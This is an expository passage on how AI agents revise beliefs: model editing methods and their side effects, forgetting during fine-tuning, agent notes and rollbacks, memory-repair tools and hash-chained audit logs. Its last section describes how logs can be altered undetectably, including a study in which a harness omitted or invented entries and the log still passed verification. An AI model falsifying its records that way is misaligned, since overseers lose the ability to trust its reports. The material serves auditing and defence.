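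A probe can meet one standard without having found belief. One set of probes identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because the label "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as "this is true". Other researchers found that a model represented truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

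All four standards apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein considered adding a fifth, for coherence across time, but decided to wait. Philosophers agree much less about how beliefs should relate across time than at one time, and researchers had no developed methods for comparing a model's beliefs before and after a change. It was also unclear how stable beliefs should be while training changes the weights. Herrmann and Levinstein thought it might be reasonable to expect some stability within one conversation, but hesitated to require any across different weights. They added that the question could become more important for models that keep learning after deployment.

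A probe fitted to the purchasing agent's May weights may also misread its June weights, so a different reading could mean that the agent's belief has changed or only that the network now encodes the same belief differently.

### How an edit changes one association

Model editing has a more modest aim, which is to change what a model answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the most studied approach. It relies on the finding that some layers of a language model, called feed-forward layers, often store facts as associations. One part of the layer computes a list of numbers called a key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns the key into another list, called a value. To change "vendor X is approved" to "vendor X is not approved", an editor would proceed as follows:

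1. Find the layers that most influence the answer. These are usually early feed-forward layers.
2. Run the model on a sentence about vendor X and record the key $k$ that the layer computes at the end of the vendor's name.
3. Search for a value $v$ that makes the model continue with "not approved".
4. Change $W$ so that it turns $k$ into $v$, while disturbing the existing associations as little as possible.

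For the last step, the editor takes a large sample of existing keys $K_0$ and their values $V_0$, and chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert (W+\Delta)k - v \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error on the new fact and the second measures the damage to old ones. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their relative importance. The best change has an exact formula:

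$$\Delta = \lambda_1 (v - Wk)\,k^\top \left(\lambda_1 kk^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}$$

An edit of this kind also affects other facts. Suppose the existing keys point evenly in all directions, and vendor Y's key overlaps with vendor X's by 0.6, where identical keys overlap by 1. The edit then moves the layer's output for vendor Y 60% as far as its output for vendor X, even though it was meant to change only X.

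*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard tests of an edit. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit. Generalization is whether it still gives that answer when the prompt is reworded, and specificity is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Researchers also measure side effects by testing the model on general tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

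### What an edit should change

An edited purchasing agent could pass all of these tests while its weights still encode the belief that it is allowed to order from vendor X. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers often can't say what else an edit should change. They describe twelve problems, some familiar from the theory of belief revision.

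Many edits leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. In AGM, the agent's plausibility ranking settles such choices, but nobody can determine a network's ranking from its weights. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, so a surprising answer after an edit may be reasonable. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked for this.

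An edit request also usually contains only a prompt and the desired answer, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". It doesn't give a source, so the model can't treat a message from the accounts department differently from one sent by the vendor. Developers want to be able to correct any belief, but they also want a model to doubt false claims from users, and the usual tests don't distinguish between these goals.

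A language model learns from text by many authors, and it may imitate different authors in different contexts instead of holding one set of beliefs. An edit could then change its answers in one context but not in another. The model can also express 80% confidence in an answer either by giving it a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit that changes one may leave the other unchanged.

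Finally, a model may have no process of belief revision for an edit to trigger. Training rewards it for predicting a fixed body of text, which does not require it to work out the consequences of new information. Hase and colleagues mention some evidence to the contrary, which is that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during fine-tuning.

### A test with a known correct answer

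To measure how far edited models fall short of the right response to an edit, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate that response. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others, so that where someone studied, for example, affects what job they are likely to have. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, including some false ones, and trained a language model with 83 million weights on them from scratch. The model memorised over 90% of the facts.

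They gave the same data to a Bayesian model that works by counting. Suppose a person could have attended only two schools, and the text names the first 8 times and the second twice. The Bayesian model adds 1 to each count, so the first school gets a probability of 9/12, or 0.75. If 90% of the first school's graduates are architects and 10% of the second's are, the probability that this person is an architect is

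$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

An edit counts as extra observations. Raising the second school's probability from 0.25 to 0.95 takes 168 further mentions of it, and the probability that the person is an architect then falls to 0.14. Each edit therefore has a stated strength, as Field recommended for uncertain evidence.

The researchers drew up 5,000 test cases and edited the language model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights. The table shows the cases in which the edit should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same subject. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the Bayesian model's, and error is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

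| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same property of another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent property of another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits took hold and left other subjects almost untouched, but in 99% of cases the model did not update the facts that should have changed as a result. In one example, changing a woman's school should have changed her most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not. Edits also often failed to carry over to sentences that simply called the new fact true. Across all edits, the model's average error on these sentences rose from 0.40 to 0.52.

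The 1% figure may overstate the fault. Hase and colleagues built the dependencies into the Bayesian model, which works out each person's job from their school alone. The language model was also trained on sentences that stated the job directly. The Bayesian standard fits Bob, who derived one belief from the other, but the language model behaved like Abe, who held each belief independently. This doesn't excuse the failure on restatements. The language model was also tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better, but earlier studies of ordinary pretrained models also found that edits often fail to change related answers.

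An edit to the weights can withdraw the vendor's approval and leave the permission to order in place, whereas Doyle's system would withdraw the permission as well.

### Thousands of edits in a row

The first locate-and-edit methods were not designed for a long series of changes. ROME (2022) changed one fact, and MEMIT (2023) changed thousands in a single batch. When researchers applied such methods repeatedly, models often failed after a few hundred edits. Ma and colleagues distinguish failures in which new edits overwrite earlier ones from model collapse, in which the accumulated changes damage the whole network until it no longer handles language properly.

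AlphaEdit, published in 2025, postponed the failure by taking earlier edits into account. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, but both had failed after 2,000 sequential edits. The model still worked when the researchers made 10,000 edits in one batch.

*MEMOIR* (2025) tested longer sequences on Llama 3. The table shows the share of edited facts that each method got right, first with the original wording and then with different wording.

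| Method | Original wording, 7,000 edits | Original wording, 15,000 edits | New wording, 7,000 edits | New wording, 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0% | not reported | 0% | not reported |
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| WISE | 59% | 43% | 57% | 41% |
| GRACE | 100% | 99% | 31% | 28% |
| MEMOIR | 92% | 87% | 85% | 78% |

GRACE keeps its edits in an added store and leaves the original weights unchanged. It reproduced nearly every edit when the prompt used the original wording but fewer than a third when the prompt was reworded, so it would do badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard.

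Liu and colleagues then showed that a sequence of edits can give exactly the same result as a batch. Their formula simplifies to

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1 (v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where $A_{j+1}$ is a running total of how strongly the existing keys and all the edited keys so far use each direction. The first bracket is the error that the current weights make on the new fact. Multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ keeps the correction away from directions that other facts already use heavily. The editor has to store only the running total, not every past edit. In practice, rounding errors can build up over a long sequence.

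The result is the same as for a batch, so the order of the edits doesn't matter, just as the order of evidence doesn't matter under conditionalization. This is a problem when a later edit is supposed to replace an earlier one. If the January edit maps vendor X's key to "approved" and the March edit maps the same key to "not approved", the formula uses both as targets and produces a value halfway between them. To revise the belief, the company would first have to remove the January pair from the calculation, which it could do only if it had kept that pair.

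Liu and colleagues also calculated how large the weights can become in the worst case. Under methods like MEMIT, this limit grows in proportion to the number of edits, and under methods like AlphaEdit, it grows with the logarithm of that number. Under their own method, it doesn't grow with the number of edits. These limits match the order in which the methods failed, but they don't explain when each one fails. AlphaEdit had failed by 2,000 edits, even though a logarithm grows very slowly.

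A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input far more than others. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the most amplified directions, and that repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting these directions largely preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

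Several other methods from 2026 reach similar numbers. In *HiEdit* (2026), the general abilities of models edited with older methods fell sharply after 5,000 edits, but models edited with the new method stayed close to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000 edits and still performed well after 20,000. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) retested the earliest edits after making 10,000 and reports that its method retained them better. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes a separate memory for short sequences of words, and after 5,000 edits the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. The older finding that a few hundred edits ruin a model is therefore out of date for simple facts.

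Ma and colleagues studied UltraEdit and RLEdit, two methods that keep working for 20,000 edits. Both keep running estimates of the average and variance of the internal signals that edits produce, and use them to rescale each new edit. Performance collapsed immediately without this rescaling. When it was used, the second half of a sequence of edits went better if the first half had already been applied, because the estimates were more accurate by then. So the same edit can succeed or fail depending on the edits before it, even if they were about unrelated facts.

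How many edits a method can make before the model deteriorates also depends on what the edits contain. Most of these tests use short facts with a subject, a property and an answer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduced a method called MOSE and reports that it preserved a model's general abilities over 4,000 such edits, while those abilities deteriorated under older methods. *ManiEdit* (2026) tried MOSE on free-form text, with a different Qwen model or setup, and the edited model's scores on three language tasks had fallen almost to zero by 500 edits. With two other methods, the scores fell that far within 100 edits. ManiEdit's own method kept the model near its original level through 500 edits, but the test ended there. A purchasing company would mostly want to teach its agent from e-mails and reports, which are closer to free-form text.

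### Forgetting during ordinary training

Fine-tuning causes catastrophic forgetting for much the same reason that edits have side effects. Take a single weight matrix and one training example that should turn key $k$ into value $v$. A training step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta(v - Wk)k^\top$ to the weights, which changes the output for any older key $k'$ by

$$\eta\,(v - Wk)(k^\top k')$$

The change is zero only if the two keys don't overlap or the new example was already correct. Unlike a locate-and-edit method, plain fine-tuning has no term that protects old associations, and it takes many such steps. It can weaken facts as well as habits such as a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

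Forgetting differs from contraction because it removes whatever happened to share weights with the new material. If the June training makes the purchasing agent forget where a vendor ships from, the agent has lost a belief that no message gave it evidence against, so the change violates the requirement of coherence across time.

One common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. This protects everything in the old examples, including beliefs the agent has since withdrawn. Training again on the company's past orders, for example, could teach the agent to trust a vendor that the accounts department has rejected. Another is to penalise changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, but this also protects mistakes. Either way, the developer needs a record of which old lessons are still valid.

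Newer work suggests that forgetting depends partly on how developers present new information. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught models new facts through stories and had them practise reasoning with those facts. The researchers divided the facts into five batches and, after each round, tested the models on all the earlier batches. Performance did not collapse, and scores on a broad test of general knowledge did not fall. The questions required combining several facts, so the work also partly addresses the consequences that Hase and colleagues found missing. But five rounds is a short history, since Cursor's Composer, with a new version about every five hours, could go through that many in little more than a day.

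### Training described as iterated revision

Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, proves that the training of some neural networks can be described as a series of well-behaved belief revisions. Each of these networks takes a string of 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1, which divides all possible inputs into those it accepts and those it rejects. Aravanis treats each input as a possible situation and the accepted inputs as the situations that the network's beliefs allow, so a network that accepts every input believes only tautologies.

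In his first example, a network with three inputs learns to answer 1 when at least two of them are 1. At first it answers 1 for all eight combinations of inputs. It then answers 0 for 000, later also for 001, and finally for 010 and 100 as well. The change to 000 amounts to revising by "at least one input is 1".

The theorem covers any sequence of belief sets $K_1, \ldots, K_n$ from such a network's training, provided that the sequence meets one condition. There is then a single revision operator $*$ and a single contraction operator $\div$, both compatible with the Darwiche-Pearl approach, such that every step has the form

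$$K_{i+1} = (K_i * p_i) \div q_i$$

for some sentences $p_i$ and $q_i$. The revision operator is lexicographic revision.

The condition is that as the network trains toward any later version of itself, the set of inputs on which the two disagree shrinks and never gains a new member. Its answer to any input can therefore change at most once during training. If it learns to accept an input and later rejects it again, the theorem no longer applies. Aravanis says that the condition often holds in practice but that a network's design doesn't guarantee it. Besides the three-input example, he illustrates it with a network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images. That network has 100 inputs and therefore $2^{100}$ possible images, so 30 images can't show that the condition holds for all of them.

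A system that keeps learning will often break the condition. In catastrophic forgetting, a network learns the right answer and then loses it. Even sound revisions can break the condition. The purchasing agent, for example, starts without the belief that the vendor is approved, adds it in January and drops it in March.

The theorem also doesn't show that belief revision determines a network's next state. Aravanis constructs $p_i$ and $q_i$ from the network's beliefs before and after each training step, so the description is available only after the step. Bradley's generalised conditioning has the same weakness. Aravanis cites a system by Schwind and colleagues that does use a form of iterated belief change as its learning rule and performs competitively with standard methods at sorting items into two classes.

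Large language models differ even more from the networks in the theorem. They give probabilities for many possible continuations, and turning these into yes-or-no answers would discard the degrees of confidence that Hase and colleagues measured. Aravanis's model also defines a network's beliefs to include all their logical consequences. A language model has to produce those consequences itself, and the one that Hase and colleagues edited often failed to accept both a fact and the statement that the fact was true.

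## Notes, version control and undoing a change

An agent that keeps what it learns in text files leaves a revision history that people can read. In two studies from October 2026, such agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out what each action does and how to win. Rules that held on earlier levels often fail on later ones, so an agent has to keep revising its beliefs.

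### A rulebook and its earlier versions

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, describe an agent that writes its beliefs about a game into a rulebook, in ordinary language. A language model with frozen weights then turns the rulebook into a program that predicts the screen after each action, and the agent uses the program to plan. As new observations arrive, the agent goes through four steps:

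1. It adds the action and the resulting screen to a log.
2. It compares the screen with the program's prediction. If they differ, it decides whether a rule is wrong or the program fails to carry out a correct rule.
3. It rewrites the rule and the program, or only the program.
4. It replays the whole log, and adopts the new version only if the program reproduces every cell of every screen. The language model must also judge that the program follows the rulebook.

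The replay protects earlier lessons because the agent rejects a repair that fits the latest screen but gets an older one wrong. It can't show that the rules are right about unseen situations. If every wall so far has stood in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the log equally well. The comparison between program and rulebook is even weaker because it relies on the language model's judgement. If that judgement is wrong, the rulebook misdescribes the program that the agent plans with, much as Ling and colleagues' model misdescribed its own weight edits.

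After each iteration, the controlling software saves the rulebook and the program in Git, a version control system that keeps every saved state of a set of files. The agent can also use this history to compare two versions of a rule, check whether it has already tried an idea, or restore a program that a later edit broke.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the agent on the Atari game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In one learning session, the agent wrote three versions of its rule for how the ball bounces. At first it sorted the points of contact into four bands, none of which sent the ball straight back. When a ball hit the centre of a paddle and returned horizontally, the agent replaced the bands with a formula centred on the middle of the paddle, which allowed a vertical speed of zero. Further hits showed that the formula predicted too high a vertical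 speed, so the agent went back to bands, but arranged them asymmetrically and limited the vertical speed to 2 pixels per frame.

When the formula failed, undoing the last change would only have restored the original four bands, which the horizontal return had already ruled out. The agent needed a third rule that fitted both sets of observations, and it could find one because the log still contained them. Someone who read only the final rulebook would see a lopsided set of bands and not know why the agent had abandoned a tidier formula.

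In Pong the replay never became exact, so Zhao and colleagues also judged the rules by how well the agent played with them. The agent won all three test games 21–0. On ARC-AGI-3 it completed all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. On three of those games, an agent that had no rulebook and revised only the program needed 677 actions, compared with 617 for the agent with the rulebook. The researchers reported no similar test without the Git history, so it is unclear how much the agent gains from being able to consult it.

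### Notes that only grow

The other study, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026), examined an agent that keeps Python scripts and written notes. Separate software logs every action and screen, and the agent reads this log but does not write to it. The study covers seven runs on three language models. The runs also differed in prompts and action limits, so they can't show which model keeps the best records.

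The agent discarded most of its scripts after moving to a new level. Wu and colleagues assigned 4,786 scripts to the level on which the agent wrote them, then tracked them across 689 transitions between levels. Of the 2,319 scripts that the agent wrote before a transition, it rewrote 523 afterwards and abandoned 1,726, or 74%. The rewritten versions typically kept the general rules of the game and dropped details such as the size of the board. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level.

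The notes, by contrast, only grew, because the agent added corrections without removing the claims they corrected. In one run of a game called wa30, the notes first describe the player as two cells wide. A later section headed "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" gives a one-cell model instead, and eighty actions after that, a "MAJOR REVISION" restores the two-cell model. The original claim was right, but the file still contains both it and the mistaken correction, 65 lines apart, with neither marked as withdrawn. In two runs of another game, the agent added a correction below a false sentence and left the sentence in place. Wu and colleagues give examples like these but no total count of corrections.

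The agent can work with contradictory notes because it can check them against the log. Of the 4,907 scripts, including some that the researchers couldn't assign to a level, 1,979 open the log. The agent also loses little by discarding a script, because it can always work out the lesson again from the original observations in the log.

The log helps less with a belief that was true when the agent formed it but has since become false. In the game m0r0, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction switches again on level 6. The old direction matches the log from level 4 because it was correct there. Three runs carried the old direction into level 5 and failed. Two of them then rewrote their scripts so that the direction had to be supplied each time, and on level 6 they found the right one within a few actions. The third corrected the stored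 direction, reused it on level 6, and failed again.

In belief revision terms, level 5 called for an update, not a revision, because the game itself had changed. The purchasing agent could protect itself as the two successful runs did, by storing an instruction to look up the vendor's status before every order instead of storing "the vendor is approved".

### Past beliefs and present ones

Wu and colleagues call the agent's notes a "dated record of past beliefs", while the current version of Memento 3's rulebook contains present beliefs. An auditor needs the dated record to explain an old order, and the purchasing agent needs the present beliefs before it places a new one.

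A single file works badly as both a record of evidence and a summary of current beliefs. If the agent only adds to its notes, it has to work out which claims still hold every time it reads them. Trusting the latest entry isn't always safe, and in wa30 it would have given the wrong answer for eighty actions. If the agent only keeps a summary of what it now believes, it loses the evidence and can no longer tell a guess from a fact. An earlier agent built by Wu and colleagues condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. It had inferred a limit on its movements from a bar on the screen, recorded this under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as certain from then on.

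Memento 3 avoids the problem by keeping the present rules in one file and the past ones in Git. A memory system can similarly mark old entries as superseded instead of deleting them. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' memories, points out that a superseded entry is still the correct answer to a question about the past. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind each claim, along with any checks that earlier revisions left unresolved.

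Git stores what changed and when, but not why. When an agent changes a rule about a game, a reader can usually work out the reason by looking up what the agent had just observed. A change of goal or persona may not be based on any observation, so somebody has to write the reason down.

### What a rollback restores

Restoring a saved version of a file is easy, but Memento 3 also guards against restoring a bad one. Rolling back the rulebook leaves the log intact, and on ARC-AGI-3 the agent can plan with an old version only after that version reproduces everything the agent has seen since. A persona cannot be checked this way because it has no log of observations that could contradict it.

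Restoring one file also leaves all the others as they are. Tallam builds her account of self-modifying agents around this difficulty. Her five layers are pretraining, later training for alignment, the agent's description of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights while in use. Each layer has four properties, scored from 0 to 1: how often it changes ($\mu$), how easily people can observe it ($o$), how easily they can reverse it ($r$), and how strongly it affects the agent's later behaviour ($c$). She combines them into a measure of how hard the layer is to govern:

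$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, here 0.05, that prevents division by zero.

| Layer | Changes ($\mu$) | Effect ($c$) | Reversible ($r$) | Observable ($o$) | Difficulty ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Alignment training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
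| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. Tallam reasonably suspects that people will watch the self-description because it is easy to read, while memory and weights matter more.

The layers also affect each other. An agent with a new self-description may notice different things and store different memories, and those memories stay when someone restores the old description. Tallam calls this a ratchet. To measure it, let $x_0$ be the agent before a series of changes and $x_1$ the agent afterwards. Let $D$ be the distance between two states of the agent, and let $R_k$ restore the first $k$ layers and leave the deeper ones alone. Her hysteresis ratio is

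$$H_k = \frac{D(x_0, R_k(x_1))}{D(x_0, x_1) + \varepsilon}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the rollback removed the whole change, and a ratio near 1 means that it removed almost nothing.

### Tallam's experiment

To estimate the ratio for a self-description, Tallam ran an agent on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description was an instruction to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The edited one was an instruction to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In two of the four conditions, the agent also built up a memory under the edited description, deciding whether to store five messages from a user. The agent then gave advice on five difficult tasks, including whether to release a security patch with incomplete data and whether to approve a vendor's contract with a vague clause.

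Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The "edited trait" score measures how strongly the answer shows the decisive style, and the last column measures how well the answer fits the description in force at the time.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Edited trait | Fit with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
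| Edited, with memory | Edited | User's messages | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original again | User's messages | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Using the trait score as the measure of distance, the ratio is

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained after the original description was back in place. Tallam takes this as preliminary evidence for the ratchet.

Each score is an average over only five answers, so if the judge rated one answer a point higher or lower, the restored average would move by 0.2 and the ratio by 0.04. Both edited conditions also reached the top of the scale, so it is impossible to tell whether the memory added anything to the edit.

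A more serious problem is that the user's messages asked for almost exactly the style that the trait score measures. The user requested the most actionable next step, quickly and with few caveats, and explained that speed mattered more than completeness for this team. An agent whose self-description had never been edited might also store these requests and answer decisively, simply because the user had asked it to. The control can't rule this out because it had no memory.

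The study lacks a control agent that keeps the original self-description throughout, receives the same five messages, and has the same chance to store them. If this agent also scored about 5.4, the remembered requests would be enough to explain the result, and the edit would have left no detectable trace. A score near 2.0 would mean the edit had changed what the agent stored or how it stored it. Researchers could then compare the two agents' memories to find the difference.

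Tallam then ran a pilot on two small models from different providers, using ten tasks and three runs of each. Instead of using a judge, she measured numerically how far each answer's meaning was from that of the control's answer. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. The memory was now a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks, so requests for speed could no longer explain the result.

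But the edit can't explain the remaining shift either. The agent with the restored description received the same original description and 50 items that it would have received if nobody had ever edited anything. The shift most plausibly comes from the effect of the 50 items on the model's style. The items were short, and one model's answers were also much shorter with them, averaging 575 characters in the restored condition against 1,580 in the control. Tallam concludes, more cautiously, that the pilot cannot separate a residue of the edit from a general effect of adding text to the context.

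She plans a larger study with a condition that restores the description and also clears the memory. She acknowledges that the model then receives exactly the same text as in the control, because the providers' systems keep nothing between calls. Comparing against this condition can show that a memory affects the agent's answers, but not that the edit affected the memory. To test the edit's effect on the memory, the study would need to have the agent write its own memory under each description.

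The ratchet is still plausible. We don't need an experiment to know that if an agent wrote a note because of an edit, restoring the old self-description does not remove the note. But the experiments don't show how often this happens or how much it matters.

### What a rollback has to track

Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent a self-description that favours quick decisions, and restores the old one after two weeks. During that time the agent has written three notes:

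- "The vendor delivered on 12 April."
- "A second quote isn't worth the wait."
- "The manager wants this week's orders placed the same day."

The agent would have stored the delivery date even without the edit. The edit may have led to the remark about second quotes, and the manager's request was probably genuine but has expired. Restoring the entire memory from before the edit would lose the delivery date, while restoring only the self-description might leave the agent still skipping second quotes. A good rollback has to trace the change's influence through everything the agent wrote later, as truth maintenance does for beliefs.

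Several groups built tools for this in 2026. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone deletes or corrects an entry from which an agent has already derived summaries, skills or other files. In systems that didn't carry such changes through to the derived material, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the invalid material stayed exposed. The paper's method withdraws everything derived from the entry, then rebuilds what it can. This reduced the exposed share to 0% when the system had a complete record of what had influenced what.

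A system called Tether creates that record as the agent works. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on long simulated conversations in which an agent checks software and later publishes it. In one example, a library passes its check because the model it uses is signed with a valid key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The warning doesn't name the library, so an agent that stores each fact separately still finds a note that the library passed and publishes the library.

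Tether stores, with each result, the exact versions it depends on. Before showing a stored pass to the agent, it follows these links and marks the pass as unsettled if any direct or indirect dependency has failed. As with Doyle's "out", the library could still pass a new check. The agent with ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had a failed dependency. With Tether, it published 0.3% and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. The method only works if Tether records each link when it first appears. When users mentioned the dependencies in different sessions from the results, the failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%.

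Once an agent has acted on a bad memory, finding the affected notes is only part of the repair. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a procedure that starts from a memory already known to be faulty:

1. Trace every later claim, plan, action and memory that explicitly drew on it. Coming later in time is not enough.
2. Keep any of these that also have support from an unaffected source.
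3. Delete the faulty memory and deactivate what has lost its support.
4. Repeat only those steps that the agent needs for a correct answer.

This repair produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 constructed cases, compared with 40.7% for erasing the whole memory and 34.0% for deleting the memories that the agent had retrieved. But when the researchers asked the same question again with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the recovered cases failed again. Repeating all the replayable steps cut this failure rate to 7.1%, but took about four times as many calls to the language model.

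The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, which matter most for the ratchet. The procedure examined 143 derived memories, of which 141 had other support, and deactivated none. Its test for other support is also lenient. If a plan fixes both a destination and a budget, one good source for the destination is enough to preserve the whole plan.

All these methods work only if somebody recorded the links. *MemTX* (2026), another system for repairing memories, lists among its inherent limits that it can't repair a derivation nobody recorded. A rollback also can't reverse everything an agent has done in the world. For example, restoring the purchasing agent's notes won't cancel a contract it signed without a second quote. MemTX cancels reversible actions and logs the others as effects that have escaped.

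A self-description is harder to handle than a revoked key because the agent has it in context on every turn. If the company counts everything in the context as an influence, it will flag every note from those two weeks as dependent on the edit, including the delivery date. If it counts only what a note cites, it will flag none of them, not even the one that should be removed, because an agent that writes "a second quote isn't worth the wait" will rarely add that its persona suggested it.

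The company can at least log which version of the self-description was in use when the agent wrote each note, so that a reviewer knows which notes to check. It could also rerun those two weeks' conversations with the old description and see which notes the agent writes this time. Tallam's experiment lacks this comparison. Rerunning the conversations takes a lot of computation, and because a language model's output varies, a note could fail to reappear in one rerun even if the edit had nothing to do with it, so several reruns would give a better answer.

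If the June fine-tuning included orders from those two weeks, the influence has also reached the weights. The company would have to retrain without those orders, starting from a saved copy of the May weights.

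## Checking the record against the system

To retrain its purchasing agent without the unwanted orders, the company needs two records, a file labelled as the May weights and a list of the orders it used for training in June. Someone may have overwritten the file, and the list may leave orders out, by accident or on purpose. An auditor has to check whether anyone has altered such a record since it was written, whether it covers every change, and whether it describes the changes correctly.

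### How a hash-chained log works

A hash function turns any text or file into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the idea to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

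*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents are allowed to do and logs each decision. It computes the hash of entry $i$ from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content $m_i$:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, i, m_i)$$

The purchasing agent's log might look like this, with invented three-character hashes in place of real ones, which are much longer:

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
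|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March: vendor's approval withdrawn | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | April: delivery time ranked above price | 7c1 | e04 |
| 3 | June: weights replaced after fine-tuning | e04 | 5b9 |

Suppose someone wants the April entry to say that price ranks above delivery time:

1. They edit entry 2. Its content now gives the hash 3da, but the log still lists e04, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.
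2. They replace e04 with 3da in entry 2. Entry 3 still contains e04 as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer fit together.
3. They put 3da into entry 3 and recompute its own hash, which becomes 81f. The whole chain is now consistent again.

Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 5b9, can detect the third step. aiAuthZ therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the system. An outside copy also exposes the removal of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. If the company keeps the only copy, an auditor still has to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that stays under its operator's control.

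Old entries may contain personal data that the company has to erase. aiAuthZ can delete the encrypted contents of an entry without breaking the chain, because it computes the hashes from a digest of the contents. The log still proves that a change took place, but the reason for the change is lost if it was in the deleted text.

### Missing and false entries

If an outsider has held 5b9 since June, an auditor can be confident that nobody has altered the three entries since then. But in May the manager also put safety first, and the log has no entry for that. The chain is still valid because it links only the entries that exist. It would also be valid if entry 3 gave a false reason for the fine-tuning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, lists completeness as a non-goal.

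The software that runs an AI agent, known as a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. They then made aider leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had gaps from rejected replies. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

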